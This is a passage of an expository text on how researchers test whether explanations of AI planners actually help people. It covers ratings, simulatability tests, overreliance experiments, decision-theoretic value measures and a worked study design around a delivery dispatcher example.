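Ten of the 12 participants wanted the checker to suggest what to change when a plan failed, for example which rule to relax. Correction sets identify such changes, but a program can compute them only if it also has a description of the possible actions. The rules a user confirms in *VeriPlan* are one part of a readable planning problem, and someone would still have to supply the rest.

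## How can one test whether an explanation worked?

A dispatcher who approves a plan after reading an explanation may have understood the reason or only found the text convincing. Researchers use five kinds of test to find out what an explanation achieved. Suppose T1 is carrying meat again and the planner sends it to the butcher first. The dispatcher asks why it doesn't go to the grocer first.

| Test | Example of a good result | What it leaves open |
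|---|---|---|
| Computed measure | The explanation has 15 words and requires one addition. | whether anyone understands it |
| Rating | The dispatcher calls it very helpful. | whether he would say the same about a false explanation |
| Prediction | He correctly predicts what the planner will do if the butcher orders knives. | whether that would be the right thing to do |
| Judging plans | He approves good rounds and rejects bad ones. | whether he could do so without an explanation |
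| Acting | He later plans a good round himself. | whether he knows why it is good |

The tests further down the table are closer to what the dispatcher needs, but they also cost more to run.

### Measures that need no reader

A program can measure thousands of explanations overnight by counting their words, the facts in a simplified problem or the seconds a solver needs. Winikoff, for example, generated 1,000 random trees of goals and actions and compared full answers to "why?" questions with contrastive ones. As the full answers grew beyond ten reasons, the contrastive ones stayed about the same length. This shows that contrastive answers are shorter, but not that people understand them better. In the airport study by Sreedharan and colleagues, an explanation's length was a poor predictor of how much time people needed.

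A more ambitious measure replaces the reader with a program that tries to use the explanation. Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, did this for directions to a hidden treasure. They compared the program's scores with people's behaviour in four preregistered experiments, meaning they had recorded their plans in advance.

In the first experiment, 50 people saw 24 complete maps and wrote directions for a partner who could see only the area around him. This produced 1,200 explanations with an average of 21 words. A language model translated the explanations into instructions for a simulated partner, who tried to follow them several times. Each explanation then got a score:

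U = −α · (number of retranslations) − β · (steps in the shortest successful attempt) + γ · (share of successful attempts)

Here α, β and γ are weights. The researchers used the scores to choose a good, a medium and a bad explanation for each map.

Another 50 people rated these 72 explanations, 50 looked for the treasure without an explanation, and 150 looked for it with one explanation per map. Ratings rose by about 18 points out of 100 with each additional level of quality. People with explanations took 7.7 fewer steps on average than people without them. Among those with explanations, people took 3.7 fewer steps with each additional level of quality. The number of words hardly predicted the ratings once the researchers controlled for the score.

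However, the score sometimes differed from people's ratings. Fifteen explanations that people rated highly didn't work well for the simulated partner. They averaged 35 words and often counted out each step. Another 19 worked well for the partner but got lower ratings from people. These averaged 17 words and relied on landmarks. A developer who tested explanations only on the simulated partner would therefore favour directions that people find too sparse.

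The study also tested directions rather than explanations of why a route was chosen. People can follow "go left until you reach the wooden box" without knowing why that is the best way, and the participants did not have to decide whether to accept a route.

### What people say about an explanation

Ratings are easy to collect and can show that people find an explanation confusing or irritating, but they only measure people's impressions. In the airport study, people were most satisfied with the full problem, even though it took them the longest.

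Winikoff's user study shows how hard such impressions can be to interpret. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three situations. One group got full explanations, one got contrastive explanations and one got none. Of the 161 respondents, Winikoff excluded 30 who failed attention checks and 27 who gave inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104.

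People given contrastive explanations trusted both systems significantly more than people given full ones. On a scale of 1 to 5, median trust in the two systems was 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, and between 3.0 and 3.2 with full ones. Without explanations, it was 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. In two of the six situations, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people given none.

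Winikoff suspects that explanations may reduce trust if they are too long or complex. But a full explanation also gives people more reasons to disagree with, so lower trust could mean they were thinking critically. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities. Winikoff describes both systems as trustworthy and counts higher trust as a success, but an explanation that made people trust any system, even an untrustworthy one, would have done equally well on this measure.

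People also didn't always prefer the explanations that earned more trust. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations and the full explanation in two others, and had no clear preference in the rest. In one situation, the contrastive explanation gave the robot's reason for flipping the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. It left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which Winikoff thinks may be what people wanted to know.

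### Predicting what the system will do

An explanation has simulatability if it helps people predict the system's behaviour. Predicting the explained action would be too easy, because the explanation usually reveals it. Researchers therefore change the situation and ask people to predict what the system will do, which tests counterfactual simulatability.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), by Yanda Chen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, defines this for language models. A person sees an input x, the model's output oₓ and its explanation eₓ, and forms a picture of how the model works:

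h : X → O ∪ {⊥}

After seeing an explanation of a model's output on one input, a person may be able to predict its output on another, or the explanation may give them no basis for a prediction. A good explanation must be general, meaning that it reveals how the model handles other inputs, and precise, meaning that people's predictions match what the model does.

A neural network might send truck T1 to the butcher first, with the explanation that this keeps the meat fresh. That explanation would be imprecise if the network also sent T1 there first with a load of knives. The explanation also gives the dispatcher no basis for predicting what happens when the driver calls in sick, so the dispatcher makes no prediction for that case, written h(x′) = ⊥.

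Researchers now often let another language model make the predictions, because this is faster than recruiting people. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested three small language models on 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same passage of text. GPT-5-mini had to predict a model's answer to the second question, with and without an explanation of its answer to the first. The gain is

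Δ = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| the sentence in the passage that influenced the answer most | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| an explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| the most influential evidence, rewritten as a fluent sentence | 1.7 to 2.4 |
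| the most influential words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Reasoning written before the answer can reveal less about how a model works than it seems to. Hong and Roth found that a model's reasoning helped GPT-5-mini predict that model's answers, but most of the gain remained when GPT-5-mini used the same reasoning to predict a different model's answers. For Llama's reasoning, the gain fell from 24.0 points to an average of 18.2. So about three quarters of it came from information about the passage, which helped GPT-5-mini find the answer that any of the models would give.

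In one example, the reasoning mentions that the passage doesn't discuss an "Office of Eastern Medicine". The second question asks when that office was founded, so GPT-5-mini could correctly predict that the model would decline to answer. This information is useful but not specific to that model. A simulatability test should therefore also measure how well the explanation predicts a different system's behaviour, and count only the difference in accuracy as insight into the original system.

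Hong and Roth acknowledge that GPT-5-mini may not benefit from the same explanations as people. A fluent sentence that hardly helps a language model might save a person a lot of effort, and a long chain of reasoning might overwhelm them.

Even perfect predictions don't show that a person can judge a plan. A dispatcher who knows that the planner always chooses a refrigerated truck for meat can predict its choice every time without knowing whether T1 would have been just as fast. If a fault in the planner always adds ten minutes to a round, he can learn to predict the extra ten minutes too.

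### Why a test needs bad plans

To find out whether an explanation helps people judge plans, researchers have to show them both good and bad plans. As an invented example, suppose dispatchers approve 80% of good plans and 40% of bad ones without an explanation. A persuasive explanation raises both figures by 15 percentage points, to 95% and 55%. An informative one raises approval of good plans to 90% and lowers approval of bad plans to 20%.

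| | No explanation | Persuasive | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves good plans | 80% | 95% | 90% |
| Approves bad plans | 40% | 55% | 20% |
| Correct decisions if all plans are good | 80% | 95% | 90% |
| Correct decisions if 90% are good | 78% | 90% | 89% |
| Correct decisions if half are good | 70% | 70% | 85% |

A test that uses only good plans would favour the persuasive explanation. So would a test in which one plan in ten is bad, although the persuasive explanation makes people approve more of exactly those plans. Let q be the share of good plans, a the approval rate for good plans and b the rate for bad ones. The share of correct decisions is then

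q · a + (1 − q) · (1 − b)

If an explanation raises both a and b by d, this share changes by (2q − 1) · d. The change is positive whenever more than half of the plans are good, even though people have become no better at telling good plans from bad ones. It is zero when there are equal numbers of good and bad plans.

Researchers should therefore report a and b separately. They can reasonably also use equal numbers of good and bad plans, but this may make people more suspicious than they would be at work, where most of the planner's suggestions are probably good.

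It also matters how often people approve good plans. A warning such as "this planner is often wrong" may make dispatchers approve fewer plans of either kind, good or bad, and they would then reject good rounds and waste time looking for better ones.

### When people check instead of trusting

Researchers measure overreliance on an AI as the share of its wrong suggestions that people accept. Earlier experiments mostly found that explanations made no difference to overreliance or increased it. Explanations should reduce it, because a wrong suggestion should come with a reason that doesn't hold up.

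Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations failed to reduce overreliance because they didn't save people any work. In a reading test, for example, checking the AI's explanation can take as much effort as reading the passage. People weigh that effort against the effort of simply agreeing, and many agree. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

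In one experiment, a simulated AI suggested exits from mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. Half of the 340 participants also saw the AI's path as a highlighted line, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests (83.5%), so neither always trusting it nor always ignoring it was an obviously better strategy.

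The highlighted path reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where people who saw it accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but it made no difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected an effect in the 25 by 25 mazes too, so the result only partly supports their account. In an unplanned analysis, they also found that people with explanations made more correct decisions in the largest mazes.

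In further experiments, overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check, for example a highlighted path instead of a list such as "left, up, right". It also fell when people could earn more for correct answers. This fits the finding that chess players spent longer on positions where thinking helped more.

The mazes were a favourable case for explanations. A path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, so people only had to follow one line. A dispatcher who wants the fastest round can't confirm that a proposed round is the fastest just by following it, because it may have no visible fault even if the planner has missed a better one.

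Making people think harder doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that tried to do this through "cognitive forcing", for example by making people wait before they saw the AI's explanation. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer right ones. They performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, which is another reason not to rely on ratings.

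A later meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that explanations didn't significantly improve people's decisions with AI, according to *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025). This is consistent with the maze experiments, because an average over many tasks can include a few in which explanations make checking much easier.

Guo and colleagues reject a stronger claim by Fok and Weld, who argued in 2024 that an explanation must let people verify the AI's suggestion if it is to improve their decisions. They object that information can also help indirectly. Suppose the dispatcher learns that the planner misses the best round in half of all problems with ten customers. He can't use this to verify any particular round, but he knows when to rely on his own experience of the roads. The objection seems right for decisions in general, but an average error rate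 doesn't explain why a particular round is better than the dispatcher's own.

### How much could the explanation have helped?

An explanation that raises the share of correct decisions by six percentage points may have helped a lot or a little, depending on how much improvement was possible. Guo and colleagues use decision theory to measure the possible improvement. They describe a task by the possible actions a, the possible states of the world s, and a payoff u(a, s). For the dispatcher, the actions are approving or rejecting a plan, the states are a good plan or a bad one, and the payoff is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one.

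An ideal user who knows only how common good plans are would always choose the action with the higher expected payoff:

R₀ = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

An ideal user who also sees some information v can choose a different action for each v:

R_V = Eᵥ[maxₐ E[u(a, s) | v]]

Guo and colleagues distinguish three values of an explanation. The theoretic value, R_X − R₀, is the most that anyone could gain by perfectly using all the facts of the case, X. The human-complementary value is R_X − R_H, where R_H is what an ideal user would score after seeing only the decisions people make without the explanation. The behavioural value is how much people actually improve when they get the explanation.

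Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the plans are good, and that dispatchers decide correctly 70% of the time without the explanation and 76% with it. An ideal user would decide correctly only 95% of the time, because a few plans fail due to roadworks that aren't on the map.

| Value | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | 95 − 50 | 45 |
| Human-complementary | 95 − 70 | 25 |
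| Behavioural | 76 − 70 | 6 |

The explanation achieved 6 of the 25 available points, or 24%. The other 19 may be missing because the explanation left out something important or because people didn't use what it contained.

This calculation assumes that R_H is 70%, the same as the dispatchers' own score. That is true if they approve 80% of good plans and 40% of bad ones, because an ideal user who saw only their decisions could do no better than follow them. But if 90% of the plans were good, the dispatchers would decide correctly 78% of the time, while an ideal user would approve every plan and score 90%, because even the plans the dispatchers rejected would mostly be good. The persuasive explanation in the earlier table also reached 90% in that case, so it helped no more than telling people that most plans are good would have.

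Some errors also matter more than others. Approving a round that spoils the meat is worse than rejecting one that works, and the payoff should reflect this. If nobody knows exactly how much worse, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the theoretic value for many different payoffs and using the lowest result.

For an ideal user, the explanation itself is worth nothing. Guo and colleagues prove this for any explanation Z that a program computes from the facts X and the AI's suggestion Y:

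R(X, Y, Z) = R(X, Y)

An ideal user could compute Z himself, so an explanation of this kind can help only people whose reasoning is limited. Guo and colleagues describe three types:

- Misinformed users work from a blurred version of the facts. An explanation helps them if they can draw conclusions from it more easily than from the facts.
- Misoptimising users have the right beliefs but don't always choose the best action, perhaps because they lack time. An explanation can help them estimate how likely the AI's suggestion is to be right, so that they know when to follow it.
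- Uninformed users have no idea how the facts or the AI's suggestions relate to what is true. They can't judge a reason, so the explanation has to state directly how likely the suggestion is to be right.

The dispatcher who overlooked the spoiled meat is most like a misinformed user. But misinformed users in the mathematical model draw the right conclusions from inexact facts and so know how uncertain they are, whereas the dispatcher drew the wrong conclusion from exact facts and was certain of it. The model also does not include the effort of reading the explanation, unless the researchers subtract it from the payoff.

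Guo and colleagues applied their measure to earlier experiments, including one in which people tried to recognise fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. Random highlights contain no information about why the AI made its choice, so they may have helped only by making people follow the AI more often, which is an advantage if the AI is better at the task. Comparing the AI's highlights only with no explanation would not have shown that random highlights produced a similar gain.

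In another experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, and none of the explanations improved their accuracy by more than about one point. According to Guo and colleagues' analysis, the explanations contained hardly any useful information that people's own judgements didn't already reflect. Researchers could have learned this from a pilot study without explanations before testing the explanations themselves.

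### Acting on an explanation

People may understand an explanation and still be unable to use it. In *VizXP*, Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2021) gave 200 participants a delivery problem with a mistake in it, such as a missing rule that aeroplanes can only fly between certain hubs. Participants made a plan, received a correction as text or a picture, answered seven questions about it and then had to fix their plan. The results cover the 169 people who made a valid first plan and passed the attention checks.

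People who saw pictures answered 5.4 questions correctly on average, significantly more than the 4.8 for people who saw text. They also fixed their plans more often (69.8% compared with 62.7%), but this difference could easily be due to chance. Eleven people answered at least six questions correctly but failed to fix their plans.

Kumar and colleagues attribute these failures to typing errors and conclude that the questions measure understanding better than the repaired plans do. That may be right, but some of the eleven may have known the rules and failed to apply them, like the dispatcher who overlooked the spoiled meat. To find out, they would have had to examine the errors in the plans.

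The hardest test is whether people do better when they no longer have the explanation in front of them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) applied this test to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and plays better than any person. They extracted concepts from the program that seemed to go beyond what chess players already knew, and used example positions to present them to four top grandmasters. All four got better at solving such positions.

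This suggests that experts can learn from a system whose choices they couldn't have found themselves. However, four people are too few to measure the effect reliably or to rule out that practice caused some of it. Players who improve on positions that illustrate a concept may still not know when to use it in a game. They might overgeneralise it, like the dispatcher who tries to send T3 over the bridge.

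### A test for one "why not?" question

The question "Why doesn't T1 go to the grocer first?" is suitable for a test because small changes to the problem reverse the right answer. In each of these cases, the planner sends T1 to the butcher first:

| Change to the problem | Grocer first | Butcher first | Is the plan good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | meat arrives after 25 min, spoiled | 35 min | yes |
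| The butcher has ordered knives. | 25 min | 35 min | no |
| The road between the shops takes 10 minutes. | 20 min, meat still fresh | 30 min | no |
| The road between the shops takes 12 minutes. | meat arrives after 22 min, spoiled | 32 min | yes |

With only two shops, most people could work this out themselves, so a real test needs more stops. It could go like this:

1. Teach participants the rules and the map, and test them on the facts. Anyone who fails should leave the study before the researchers assign people to groups. The remaining participants all know the problem, so the test measures their reasoning.
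2. Run a pilot study without explanations and add stops until people make about 70% correct decisions. Use an exact solver to determine which plans are good.
3. Divide participants into three groups. One sees only the plan, one also sees the explanation, and one sees an equally long text of true but irrelevant facts. The third group serves the same purpose as the random highlights in the hotel reviews.
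4. Show each person ten good and ten bad plans in random order. The bad plans should come from realistic errors. The planner may be using an old driving time, or it may have stopped before it had compared every round. The method being tested then explains the bad plans just as it explains the good ones.
5. Ask participants to approve or reject each plan. Give every group the same time limit, pay for correct decisions and record how long each decision takes, including the time spent reading.
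6. Take the explanations away and change the problem again, for example by fitting T1 with a cool box or replacing it with T3. Ask participants to choose the best round themselves.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 76% at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 850 decisions per group. If each person judges 20 plans, that is 43 people per group. The study would need more people than this because decisions by the same person tend to be alike.

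The researchers should decide beforehand how they will interpret the results. Compared with the group that read irrelevant facts, the main patterns would mean the following:

| Approval of good plans | Approval of bad plans | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | The explanation persuaded people. |
| falls | falls | It made them more suspicious. |
| stays the same or rises | falls | It helped them judge the plans. |
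| stays the same | stays the same | It made no difference, or people didn't read it. |

If people judge the plans better but do no better in step 6, the explanation is still useful, though they will need a new one for every plan. If they send T3 over the bridge in step 6, they have learned the wrong rule from the explanation.
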